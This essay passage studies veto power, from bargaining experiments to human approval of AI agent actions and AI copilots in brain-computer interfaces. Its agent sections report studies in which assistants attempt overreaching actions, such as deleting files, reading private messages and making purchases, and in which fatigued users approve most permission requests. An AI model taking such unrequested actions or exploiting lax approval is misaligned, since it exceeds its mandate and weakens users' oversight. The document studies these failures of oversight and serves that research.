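A blocker can punish an unfair offer without losing anything when a refusal hurts only the proposer. When it hurts only the blocker, the refusal is only a protest, and a proposer interested only in money has no reason to avoid it. The setter model predicts the same low offer in the ultimatum game as in the second case, because under its assumptions no one refuses a positive amount in either.

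In Bolton and Zwick's 1995 experiment, proposers took the larger share much more often when a refusal could not cost them anything. This suggests that much of the generosity in ultimatum games comes from fear of a refusal, and that the right to refuse is weak if the proposer loses nothing when it is used.

A veto can also vary in strength. In a generalized ultimatum game, a refusal shrinks both shares by some fraction instead of wiping them out. Güth and Kovács used three degrees of veto power. Before the games, they asked the players who would receive the offers what sure payment they considered as good as playing each version. Proposers feared a stronger veto more, but the players who held the veto cared only about having one, not how strong it was. If this is true in general, people may be content with a right to refuse that gives them little influence.

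In *Veto Power in Committees* (2010), Kagel, Sung and Winter compared committees with and without a veto player, where members had to keep bargaining after a refusal. Committees with a veto player took longer to decide and reached less consensus. Members without a veto were much more willing to compromise than the veto player was. The veto also greatly increased its holder's power as a proposer, which supports the view, drawn from repeated bargaining, that a veto is worth most to someone who can also propose.

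### Approving what an AI agent proposes

In these games, the person who can refuse gets a few simple offers and can easily see what each is worth. A person supervising an AI agent may get dozens of requests in an hour, most of them harmless, and has to judge what each would do.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 scripted actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport, and the other seven went beyond the tasks, which Yan calls overreach.

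The participants worked under three designs:

- **Approve each action:** 34 people allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Model screening:** 44 people decided on the ten actions that a language model had flagged, including all seven overreaching ones. The other eight ran automatically.
- **Own rules:** 35 people first chose a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. The assistant could go ahead, ask, or never do it. These people saw prompts only for actions under an "ask" rule.

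The table shows how often people approved the overreaching actions when a prompt appeared.

| Overreaching action | Approve each action | Model screening | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
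| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All prompts | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 133 of 199 (67%) |

People asked to approve each action refused about 60 percent of the overreaching actions and about 6 percent of the necessary ones. They spent about eight seconds on each decision. These results are good evidence that people can use a right to refuse with some care, at least over 18 prompts in one short session.

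Approving an action that nobody requested is not always a mistake. Many people would be glad to have an assistant confirm their flight without being asked. When the phone call is excluded, the group that had to approve each action let through about a third of the overreaching ones. Some of these approvals may also have been deliberate, since a traveller might want insurance.

Comparing approvals with the participants' own earlier answers is a stricter test. Before the simulated day, Yan asked them whether an assistant should do such things automatically, ask first or never do them. In the group with its own rules, 56 prompts concerned an overreaching action of a kind the person had said the assistant should never take, and the person approved 24 of them. Participants may have reconsidered once they saw the particular case, but the study cannot show why they approved.

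### Why people with their own rules approved more

The group that wrote its own rules had an approval rate of 67 percent, but this does not show that writing rules makes people approve more. Yan warns that the comparison is conditional, because these participants saw a prompt only if they had earlier chosen "ask". Anyone who had ruled out access to private data was never asked for it, so those who saw a prompt were probably more willing to say yes. The analysis of approvals was also exploratory.

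This selection explains only part of the difference. For private messages, 10 of the 35 people had chosen "never", two had chosen to let the assistant go ahead, and 17 of the remaining 23 approved the request. The assistant read the messages of 19 of the 35 people (54 percent), compared with 35 percent in the group asked to approve each action. Across all seven actions, 60 percent of overreach went ahead in the group that set its own rules and 40 percent in the other group.

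Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of the rules, because the designs also differed in what people saw and when. Yan added people to the rules group after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar in the original sample. The difference between the rules group and the model-screening group was smaller and was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

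Rules set in advance help a person with a right to refuse only if she commits to an answer, and the participants rarely did. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and automatic approval for 10. For private data, "never" would have stopped all the overreach without blocking any necessary action, yet only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Choosing "ask" was reasonable because they did not know what requests would come, but it left every request to be decided when it arrived.

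Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, with no reliable difference in their ratings, although the assistant got away with more in one group than in the others. As in the experiment by Güth and Kovács, people seem to value having a right to refuse largely regardless of what it achieves. Surveys that ask users whether they feel in control are therefore poor evidence that they are.

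The simulation put nobody's money or data at risk, which may have made people more willing to approve. But they knew their job was to judge the assistant, which may have made them more careful than most people at work, who have other things to do.

### Fatigue, hurry and habit

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied people who handle such requests at work. They interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

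| What respondents said about permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| They read them carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim them | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| They look more closely when a request is unexpected | 63.6% |

These are self-reports from volunteers, and Salerno and colleagues think the share who report becoming less careful is probably an underestimate. People may not notice a gradual change in their own attention, or may not like to admit it.

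Interviewees gave several reasons for approving requests. Some found the number of requests exhausting. One complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a faster tool. Another worried about permissions at first but stopped worrying after a series of similar requests. One person admitted to approving requests without much thought when rushing to meet a deadline.

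People also approve actions without reading carefully for reasons that have little to do with fatigue. Several people paid less attention when the agent worked in an isolated environment where it could do limited damage. Some trusted an agent after it had performed reliably several times. In both cases the expected harm from a careless approval is lower, so reading less carefully may be a sensible use of time. A person who clicks "approve" may therefore want the action, trust the agent, rely on another safeguard, or be tired.

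Salerno and colleagues conclude that an AI system should not treat repeated approvals as evidence of a stable preference. Some systems use past decisions to predict what a user will permit. If such a system counts approvals given out of fatigue as consent, it will act more freely where the user has stopped paying attention, and the outcome will reflect her habit of approving rather than her wishes.

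### A developer's approval rates

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks users for permission before it runs certain commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 percent of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 percent. The difference is not good evidence of a trend, because the agent, its users and the kinds of request may all have changed.

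Anthropic interprets the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex. The rate could equally mean that nearly all the requests were fine. The company acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and a careful user would also approve nearly all of them.

Users refuse much more often when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole piece of work, rejecting 39 percent of plans. A plan settles many later steps at once, and users can compare it with what they wanted without understanding a technical command. Plans also come up less often. The comparison suggests that people refuse more when a decision is larger and easier to judge, although they may also reject a plan just to ask for improvements.

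Anthropic had a research vendor test whether users notice a dangerous request. The 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, though nothing harmful ran if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

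Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. This fits the interview accounts of fatigue. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been faster and less careful from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop.

Anthropic published these results to support its decision to replace most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human review works poorly. The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and the refusal rate might be higher among people whose own work a bad command could destroy. Still, a rate as low as 13.6 percent makes it doubtful that a permission request alone gives users much protection.

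People can stop an agent by interrupting it as well as by refusing its requests. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically more often than new users but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have moved from judging each proposal to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. A low refusal rate may therefore understate their control, provided they notice the problem in time, since an interruption cannot undo a message the agent has already sent.

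### Following wrong advice

People also accept bad advice on questions they are well qualified to judge. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other available information points against it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured it by giving radiologists suggestions the researchers knew were wrong.

In one experiment, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The suggested category was correct for all of the first ten images, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

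| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

A radiologist who answered correctly after a wrong suggestion must have overruled it, so the last column gives the minimum rate at which each group overruled wrong suggestions. The true rate may be higher, because some radiologists may have rejected the suggestion but chosen another wrong category. Experience helped, but only five of the radiologists were very experienced, and even they were wrong more than half of the time when the suggestion was wrong.

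These radiologists could do more than refuse the system's suggestion. They could enter any category they liked, which Montesquieu would have called the power of resolving, yet the suggestion strongly influenced their decisions. A proposer can therefore still influence people who have the right to write their own answer, if they start from the proposer's answer.

The ten correct suggestions at the start may also have made the radiologists too trusting. In practice, people using a system that is usually right see mostly correct suggestions for months, which makes its rare errors harder to catch.

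### Whether it is worth the effort to check

A person might approve without reading because checking is not worth the effort. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) uses an economic model to study this problem. A principal, such as an employer, gives the right to decide either to a worker or to an AI. The AI's choices are closer to what the principal wants. But the worker can make an effort to learn what the options are worth, and has less reason to do so if the AI will decide.

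Athey, Bryan and Gans found that a principal who wants the worker to make an effort is more likely to let the worker decide. The principal may also invest less in making the AI reliable, or choose an AI that may be biased, because a worker who can safely follow the AI has little reason to think for herself.

A simpler example shows how this could happen. Suppose a worker sees the AI's suggestion and has the final say. If she studies the case, she finds the right answer 70 percent of the time and follows the AI otherwise. If she does not study it, she always follows the AI. Studying takes effort, so she does it only if it would raise the chance of a right decision by more than five percentage points.

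| How often the AI is right | What studying would add | Whether she studies | How often the decision is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 points | Yes | 94% |
| 90% | 7 points | Yes | 97% |
| 95% | 3.5 points | No | 95% |
| 99% | 0.7 points | No | 99% |

When the AI's accuracy improves from 90 to 95 percent, the decisions get worse because the worker stops checking. An AI deciding alone must be right more than about 98 percent of the time to do better than the worker could with a slightly unreliable AI. The worker has the same right to refuse in every row, but she never uses it in the last two. Like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal, she has formal authority while the AI has real authority.

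People might approve nearly everything without being careless, because when harmful requests are very rare, reading each one may take more effort than it is worth. However, the person who saves the effort may not be the one harmed by a bad approval. A programmer who approves a command that deletes a company's data loses much less than the company does, so she will check less than the company would like.

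Effort alone does not explain all the evidence. The dangerous command in Anthropic's test was just as dangerous after 50 prompts as at the start, but by then a tester might have been tired, or might have learned from 50 harmless prompts that the next was probably harmless too. The difference matters when designing an approval system, because fewer prompts would help a tired person but would not make someone check if they had concluded that the agent is reliable.

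### Counting refusals of harmful proposals

An overall approval rate does not show how well people use a veto. Suppose two people each receive 1,000 proposals, 10 of them harmful. One refuses all 10 harmful proposals and 20 harmless ones. The other refuses 30 harmless proposals and approves all the harmful ones. Both approve 97 percent, and a person who made no mistakes would approve 99 percent.

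The relevant measure is the share of harmful proposals that people refuse. It should come with the share of harmless proposals they refuse, because someone who refused everything would score perfectly on the first measure and get nothing done.

In the running example, the share of harmful offers the blocker refuses determines what the proposer does. Suppose she always accepts 0.6 but refuses an offer of 1, which is worse for her than the fallback, with probability *r*. Asking for 1 then gives the proposer 1 − *r* on average, while 0.6 is certain, so the proposer asks for 1 whenever the blocker refuses it less than 40 percent of the time. A blocker who refused 13.6 percent of harmful offers would face them constantly, while one who refused 60 percent would rarely see them.

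The threshold depends on the example's numbers and applies only to a proposer that adjusts its offers to the refusals it expects. Like the proposers in Bolton and Zwick's experiment, an AI agent may lose nothing when a user refuses, unless its developer trains or instructs it to take refusals into account. If the agent does not respond to refusals, each one prevents one harmful action but does not improve the next proposal.

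An experiment could measure how often people refuse dangerous requests by placing harmless imitations in their ordinary work. The researchers would have to get consent first, place the imitations at random, and keep them as rare as real dangers. They could then compare people who had seen ten prompts that day with people who had seen a hundred. They could also show the same people the same requests later, without a deadline. If people refused 90 percent of the harmful requests when they had time but only 10 percent at work, most of their approvals of those requests at work would reflect the conditions there rather than what they wanted.

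## What users of AI-assisted brain-computer interfaces can propose and block today

A paralysed person using a brain-computer interface may have to refuse a request with the same brain signals they use for everything else, whereas a programmer supervising an AI agent can click a button. The computer may be able to tell only a few of the person's signals apart. The person's power to propose or block therefore depends on which signals the device can read and on what the software does between reading them and acting.

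### From brain signal to action

In a BCI, electrodes record brain activity, a decoder infers what the user intends, and a device such as a cursor or a robotic arm acts on that inference. The user sees what happened and adjusts. Electrodes inside the head give a clearer signal but require surgery. Electrodes on the scalp, which record an electroencephalogram (EEG), carry little medical risk, but their signal is so noisy that some people find these devices too frustrating to use.

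*Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes an EEG system built at the University of California, Los Angeles. The user wears a cap of 64 electrodes. Twenty times a second, a neural network uses the last second of the recording to estimate which of four movements the user is making or attempting. A second program, a Kalman filter, combines each estimate with the earlier ones to set the cursor's speed and direction, and adapts as the brain signals drift.

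One of the four participants was paralysed from the waist down. He tried to move his left leg to move the cursor left, his right leg to move it right and both legs to move it up. He stayed still to move it down. Doing nothing was therefore a command, and he had no way to tell the decoder to leave the cursor where it was. The other three participants moved their legs to move the cursor down, but their decoder had no category for rest either.

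Brad Smith has ALS, a disease that attacks the nerves controlling movement. His Neuralink brain implant uses signals related to his tongue to move a cursor and signals related to his jaw to click. According to Fox News' *Brain implant enables ALS patient to communicate using AI*, he worked with the company's engineers on a "parking spot" where the cursor stays while he watches a video or naps.

An AI can help a BCI user by interpreting the signal, by completing an action the user has begun, or by drafting content such as a message. Some systems use AI only to interpret the signal. At the University of California, San Francisco, a paralysed man grasped, moved and dropped objects with a robotic arm by imagining himself making the movements. According to UCSF Health's *How a Paralyzed Man Moved a Robotic Arm Using a Brain-Computer Interface*, the AI adjusts for changes in his brain activity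 as he learns. *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control* describes a participant with paralysis in all four limbs who controlled three groups of fingers separately, hit 76 targets a minute and flew a virtual quadcopter.

In the newest of these results, UC Davis Health (2026) reports that a person with ALS used a BCI at home to communicate and work without help from researchers. One decoder turns brain signals into text and another moves a cursor. In all three systems, the user initiates each action. A decoding error can replace the action the user intended, but no other party chooses what to propose.

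### A copilot for the cursor

In a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in September 2025, the UCLA team added two "copilots", AI programs that help complete an action. In the cursor task, a target lit up at one of eight places on a circle, and the participant had 24 seconds to move the cursor there and hold it for half a second. Each target was 2.3 cm wide.

The copilot had the positions of nine possible targets, the eight on the circle and one at the centre, but no information about which one had lit up. It had to infer this from the cursor's movements. At each step it gave every target a strength between 0 and 1, and the targets then attracted the cursor much as electric charges would. The program combined this pull with the decoded signal:

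cursor velocity = 0.6 × (velocity decoded from the brain) + 0.3 × (velocity from the copilot)

The published improvement in targets hit per minute was 3.9 times for the paralysed participant and 2.1 times for the other three, according to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*. The preprint had reported 4.3 and 2.3 times.

Most of the gain came at the end of the movement. The copilot did not significantly reduce the time participants needed to first reach a target. But without it, the cursor tended to slip off again, and the copilot cut the median time spent getting it to stay on the target from 4.74 seconds to 0.05. Participants still mostly chose the direction themselves, while the copilot did most of the fine positioning.

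With the copilot, participants in Lee and colleagues' study had a median success rate of 100 percent. They aimed at different targets from one trial to the next, and the cursor nearly always ended up on the right one. By the sensitivity test, their wishes determined the result, at least among the eight targets. The copilot also inferred the right target in every successful trial, but this is weaker evidence because, as Lee and colleagues note, a trial could not have succeeded otherwise. The researchers told participants which target to aim for, however, and no trial asked anyone to stop the cursor at a point that was not on the copilot's list.

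The participants could override the copilot only by steering against it. The formula gives the user's signal twice the weight of the copilot's, but the copilot's pull varies and generally grows as the cursor approaches a target. A user would therefore have less freedom the closer the cursor is to a target.

The training may have made it even harder to leave a target. Lee and colleagues trained the copilot on simulated cursor movements with the delays and errors typical of EEG. The simulated user kept the same goal throughout each trial, so the training included no changes of mind. The cursor also had to stay on the target for two seconds during training, instead of half a second, to encourage the copilot to keep it there. This helps a user who wants that target but hinders one who has just chosen another.

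### A copilot for the robotic arm

With the second copilot, the user did all the steering. A camera and an image-recognition program located four coloured blocks and four crosses on a table. Whenever the arm came within 2.54 cm of a block, it picked the block up without further command. It put the block down when it came within the same distance of a cross or of the block's original position.

Without the copilot, the user had to keep the arm within a small area for four seconds to trigger a grasp. The hold was a kind of confirmation, since a user who did not want the block could move on before the time was up, but it was very hard to do with EEG. The supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025) gives the number of trials in which participants moved one block to the right cross.

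| Participant | Without the copilot | With the copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed participant | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| First participant without paralysis | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Second participant without paralysis | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Third participant without paralysis | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

Lee and colleagues consider it an advantage that the copilot needs no separate signal for grasping, but this means that coming close to a block counts as consent to pick it up. A user can refuse a block only by steering around it, which is hard to do precisely with EEG. Staying still did not help the paralysed participant, because the arm then moved back towards its base and would pick up any block it came close to on the way.

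He did much better in a longer task, in which participants had to move four blocks to four crosses in a given order, and 93 percent of his blocks ended up in the right place. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that this took him about six and a half minutes, compared with a median of a little over two for the others. In the shorter task, picking up the wrong block counted as a failure. In the longer one he could put it back, and the arm waited five seconds after each action before starting another, which gave him time to steer away. The two tasks also differ in layout and scoring, but his better result in the longer one suggests that much of his success depended on being able to undo mistakes.

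### When the software has the last word

In the arm task, the user steers and the software finishes, but in other systems the software can revise the user's command. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) describes earlier work in which a copilot receives the user's command and carries out an action of its own, such as the feasible action closest to the user's. In these systems, the user proposes an action and the copilot can amend it.

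*Shared Autonomy with IDA* describes a copilot that interferes less. Without being told the goal, the copilot estimates the value of its own action and of the user's, and steps in only when its own looks better. Otherwise the user's command goes through unchanged. The paper claims that this improves performance and preserves the user's autonomy. The user may well act alone most of the time, but the copilot's estimate determines when it intervenes.

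Software can also be the blocker. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* found that 18 of the papers it covered, or 27 percent, explicitly discussed control shared between the decoder and sensors on the device. Designers used shared control mainly for emergency stops, obstacle avoidance and partly automatic navigation. An emergency stop lets the machine veto the person's command. In *Copilot-Assisted Second-Thought Framework for Brain-to-Robot Hand Motion Decoding* (2026), a copilot tested with a simulated robotic arm re-evaluates and refines the decoded hand positions.

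A check of this kind gives the software a veto over the user, but it can still serve the user's wishes, because the command it stops may not be what the user meant. Suppose a decoder reads 80 of every 100 commands correctly, and a check stops 15 of the 20 misreadings and 4 of the correct commands. Of the 81 commands that remain, 76 are what the user wanted, so the share of correct actions rises from 80 to about 94 percent.

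If the check relies on what people usually do, it is more likely to treat an unusual command as a misreading, even when the system read it correctly. It will let a user reach for a cup to drink, but it may stop one who wants to push the cup off the table. Because unusual commands are rare, the average rate of wrongly blocked commands would hide this.

### Choosing from what the software offers

In some systems, the user approves steps that the designers have already fixed. In *Feasibility and safety of shared EEG/EOG and vision-guided autonomous whole-arm exoskeleton control*, seven people without paralysis wore a motorised arm support to drink from a cup in five steps: reach, grasp, drink, move back and release. The user started each step with a brain signal or an eye movement, and the machine carried it out. Participants started three quarters of the steps within 1.9 seconds with eye movements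 and within 4.1 seconds with brain signals.

These users could decide when each step began, but not what the step was. They could refuse a step only by waiting, and the effect of waiting depended on the stage of the task. If they waited before the reach, the arm stayed at rest, but if they waited with the cup at their mouth, the cup stayed there.

A newer robot offers slightly more choice. In *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Dossa and colleagues, 2026), 18 healthy participants wore a display that overlaid labels on the scene in front of them. They selected an object by looking at it, then imagined a movement to choose between "Place" and "Use". They used the system to drink, use a drawer and operate an oven, and rated it "Good" on a standard usability scale. The user proposes the object, but the software supplies the possible actions,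 so someone who wanted to hand the cup to a friend would find no label for that. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested the system with the people it is meant for.

*Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* notes that highly automated systems can outperform direct control by brain signals, yet users in earlier work preferred to have more control. They may have wanted more influence over the result or simply to take part in the movement, and the two preferences call for different designs. A user who wants influence might be content to choose the object and leave the reaching to the robot, but a user who wants to take part would not.

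### Messages that a chatbot drafts

The clearest case of an AI proposing and a person approving is in conversation. Smith cannot speak, and typing with a cursor is slower than talking. An app he helped create listens to the conversation and uses Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to offer him several replies. The app also uses an AI clone of his old voice. When a friend wanted a present for a girlfriend who loves horses, the app suggested a bouquet of carrots. Smith said the app "is not perfect, but it keeps me in the conversation".

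Synchron, another implant company, announced a similar feature in 2024 that uses OpenAI's models. Its implant sits in a blood vessel near the part of the brain that controls movement, so it does not require open brain surgery. The feature drafts replies that take account of context, including the user's emotion. NBC San Diego reports that it can draw on text, audio and images. According to Xataka On's *ChatGPT Is Now Integrated Into Synchron’s Brain Implants*, the user then picks one of the replies with a mental "click". Synchron says it does not share users' brain data with OpenAI.

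Mark, a user with ALS, said that the suggested replies occasionally contained a swearword, as his own do. A reply in the user's style is quicker to accept, but it may not be what he would have said. A stranger could not tell the difference, and after enough replies Mark might struggle to tell as well.

In both systems the chatbot writes the options and the user chooses among them. Smith can also reject every suggestion and write his own reply with a virtual keyboard, so he can propose as well as refuse, but typing is slow. In a live conversation the others may have moved on by the time he finishes, and they may also take his silence as an answer. The longer it takes to type a reply, the more likely he is to accept a suggestion that doesn't match what he wanted to say.

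### Who has which role

The table compares six of these systems. Some entries in the last two columns are inferred from how each system takes commands, not from tests of what happens when a user tries to stop it.

| System | Who generates the options | Who selects | How the user can stop an action | If the user does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA cursor | Researchers fix nine targets | User and copilot together | Steer against the copilot | The paralysed participant's cursor moves down |
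| UCLA robotic arm | Software locates the blocks and crosses | The user, by steering close to one | Steer away in time, or put the block back afterwards | The paralysed participant's arm moves towards its base and may pick up a block |
| Drinking exoskeleton | Designers fix the order of steps | The user starts each step | Do not start the next step | The arm waits |
| Robot with labels | The user picks the object, and software offers two actions | The user | Choose neither action | The robot has no command to carry out |
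| Smith's chat app | Grok, or Smith if he types | Smith | Choose none of the replies | The app says nothing for him |
| Synchron chat | An OpenAI model | The user | Choose none of the replies | The user sends no message |

The UCLA systems are the only ones here in which an AI helps complete a movement in progress, and the only ones in which the user can cause an action by doing nothing. The other systems wait for the user to choose. This is safer, but each choice requires a signal the decoder can read, and a long series of choices could tire users as permission requests tire programmers. The UCLA design spares users this effort by removing the pause in which they could easily refuse.

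A pause also protects the user only if the decoder reads the refusal correctly. In the robot with labels, an error in decoding the imagined movement could turn "Place" into "Use", and the robot would then carry out an action the user never chose.

### When the software misreads the user

Lee and colleagues warn that sharing control with a copilot may reduce users' autonomy, which could frustrate them and make them perform worse. Their study includes a small example. In four of the paralysed participant's seven longer trials, the copilot tried to infer more about what he wanted by using the direction in which he was steering as well as the arm's distance from each block or cross. Twice the arm failed to put a block down where he had brought it, and once it picked up the wrong block. Each error delayed him by 5 to 18 seconds. In the remaining trials the copilot used distance alone, a cruder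 rule that is easier for a user to predict.

Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer who did not take part in the study, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* that the AI helps to decode the user's intentions "without taking control away from the user". His claim is fair for a task in which the copilot's list included every target the participants were asked to reach. Fernández also stressed that the study had only one patient and no control group, and that its tasks did not resemble daily life.

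In daily life, nobody gives the copilot a list of possible targets. Lee and colleagues suggest that a camera or a program reading the screen could find them, such as the buttons on a web page. The software would then determine which goals the copilot could help with. A user who wanted something else would have to reach it with little help, or while the copilot pulled towards something nearby. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review from January 2026, lists places with unknown targets or changing conditions among the problems still to solve.

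The ability to refuse may also vary between people and from day to day. The UCLA team tried two other people with paraplegia for a single day and stopped because the decoder could not read their attempted leg movements well enough. Other movements, which the team did not test, might have worked better. The participant who continued reported that decoding was worst when his pain and tingling were strongest, and the researchers left out one session because of severe phantom pain. If the same signals carry his refusals, his veto will be least reliable on the days when he is in the most pain.

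## Which role a person would keep if an AI proposed and the brain approved

Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink made Smith's implant, wants such devices to do more than let people type and move a cursor. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes him as saying that Neuralink's long-term purpose is a link to the brain so fast that "we can be symbiotic with AI". He thinks fingers are too slow. Muskwiki, an online compilation of his remarks, quotes him as saying that people "could better align collective human will with AI" if they could put out information much faster. He compares a slow human to a tree, which can hardly express anything, so nobody can do what it wants.

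The claim is still current. Olson's January 2026 column, *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price*, reports that Musk plans to raise production of the implants in 2026 so that humans can keep pace with superintelligent AI, which might one day go wrong.

One reply is that a slow partner's approval becomes a formality. If an AI can draft a thousand plans while a person reads one, the person either delays everything or approves plans without reading them. A faster link between brain and computer would help only if people could choose faster than they can speak or type. Zheng and Meister argue that they can't, and predict that Musk could communicate with a computer just as fast by telephone as through such a link.

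### The four tests

The tests of control depend mainly on things other than speed, although both sides assume that speed determines who is in charge. Suppose the proposer in the standing example is an AI that wants 1, and the blocker is a user who wants 0.3 and answers with a brain signal. The AI offers 0.6, as it would if the user answered with a button, and a faster signal only gets them to 0.6 sooner. By the setter model's standard, the AI has control in both cases.

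The argument that a person controls a decision because they can veto it is the same whether they respond with a brain signal or a button. But a paralysed user's veto is often weaker, because refusing a proposal may leave them silent or thirsty.

A brain link also creates a new way to lose options, because the decoder recognises only certain signals. If it can read "yes" and "no" but nothing that means "something else", the user cannot raise an option that the AI left out. This can happen even if neither the AI nor the user intended it.

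On the sensitivity test, the user scores 2 if the AI adjusts its offers to account for likely refusals, and 0 if the user approves everything. However, the brain link may carry more than the user's answers. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, compares a high-bandwidth BCI to a "side-channel probe" because it could detect preferences and emotions the user has not chosen to express.

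The effect on the user's control depends on the AI's aims. An AI that tries to do what the user wants could read the 0.3 and offer it, giving the user exactly the preferred outcome without the user proposing anything. An AI that still wants 1 would learn that it can safely ask for 0.6, where a less informed proposer might have had to offer a menu that included 0.3. Musk's argument works in the first case, but in the second the extra bandwidth helps the AI and leaves the user worse off.

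Some interfaces also send signals into the brain. Carolina Aguilar, who runs the implant company INBRAIN, writes in *How can we achieve the responsible development of brain-computer interfaces* that her company is working with Microsoft on AI that learns from a patient's brain signals and adjusts the stimulation automatically. The AI is intended for medical treatment, and Aguilar does not claim it would keep people in charge of AI. The patient would agree to the treatment, but the software would choose each adjustment. If the stimulation affected mood or motivation, it might also change what the patient wanted, so an observer would need the extended sensitivity test. Aguilar wants people to control how companies collect, interpret and use their neural data. That would protect privacy and keep a proposer from learning exactly how much a user will accept.

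### How late a person can stop

Approval by brain signal raises a question about timing, because the signals that precede an action begin before the person has finished deciding. The readiness potential, a slow change in the EEG, starts more than a second before a spontaneous movement. Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015), in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, tested whether people can still cancel the movement after the readiness potential begins.

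*Brain-Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Neuroscience and Advanced Mental State Assessment* (Schultze-Kraft, 2016) reports the results of an experiment in which ten participants each played a game against a computer. They sat with one foot beside a pedal and could press it whenever they liked while a light was green, but had to hold still if it turned red. They earned a bonus for pressing before the light changed. At first it changed at random times. Then a program trained on each person's EEG turned it red whenever it detected a readiness potential. Before the last stage, the researchers told participants that the computer was trying to predict them and asked them to be unpredictable.

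| What the participant did | Random red light | Red light from the EEG program | EEG program, after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed while the light was green | 66.5% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Pressed after the light turned red | 1.2% | 19.5% | 22.8% |
| Began to move, then stopped | 2.2% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| Did not move after the red light | 30.1% | 33.5% | 30.0% |

When the light turned red more than about 200 milliseconds before the leg muscle became active, participants hardly ever moved. If it turned red later, they could not help starting to move, although they sometimes stopped before the pedal went down, which took about 300 milliseconds. The readiness potential therefore does not commit a person to act. Trying to be unpredictable made no detectable difference to the readiness potential.

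The last row of the table is ambiguous, because the program may have raised a false alarm or the participant may have cancelled a movement in time. Schultze-Kraft checked a second brain signal of movement preparation, which the program had not used. Based on that signal, 58.9 percent of these trials were classified as movement preparation, compared with 50 percent expected by chance, so participants had probably cancelled a movement in at least some of them.

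The 200-millisecond figure comes from ten people making one kind of foot movement. *Probing for Intentions* reports another estimate, by Matsuhashi and Hallett, of about 130 milliseconds. By either estimate, people can change their minds until a fraction of a second before they move.

A device that acts on the readiness potential would take away the person's chance to cancel. In about a third of the trials, the program reacted and the person never moved. If the program had pressed the pedal itself in those trials, it would have acted for someone who had no intention of pressing or was still free to cancel. Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues (2016), in *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, warn that devices that speed up actions this way may act on premature intentions and rule out a last-moment veto.

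The extra speed can be useful. Blankertz and colleagues describe a driving simulator in which EEG and muscle signals revealed that a driver was about to brake hard. Automatic braking could have saved about 130 milliseconds, or 3.66 metres at 100 kilometres an hour. But the driver might have been about to swerve instead, and braking earlier leaves the driver less time to change the decision.

Refusing an AI's proposal takes much longer than cancelling a movement. The participants in the pedal game knew what they were about to do and only had to react to a colour. A user has to understand a proposal first, and the people in Yan's study took about eight seconds per decision. If an AI acts unless the user refuses within one second, the user can stop only actions they already expected.

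If the AI waits for approval, the veto works, but a user who takes eight seconds per proposal can answer at most 450 an hour, however fast the AI is. Anyone who finds this too slow will be tempted to shorten the wait or count silence as consent. The user would then become the formality that critics of merging expect, because of a rule about silence that someone chose.

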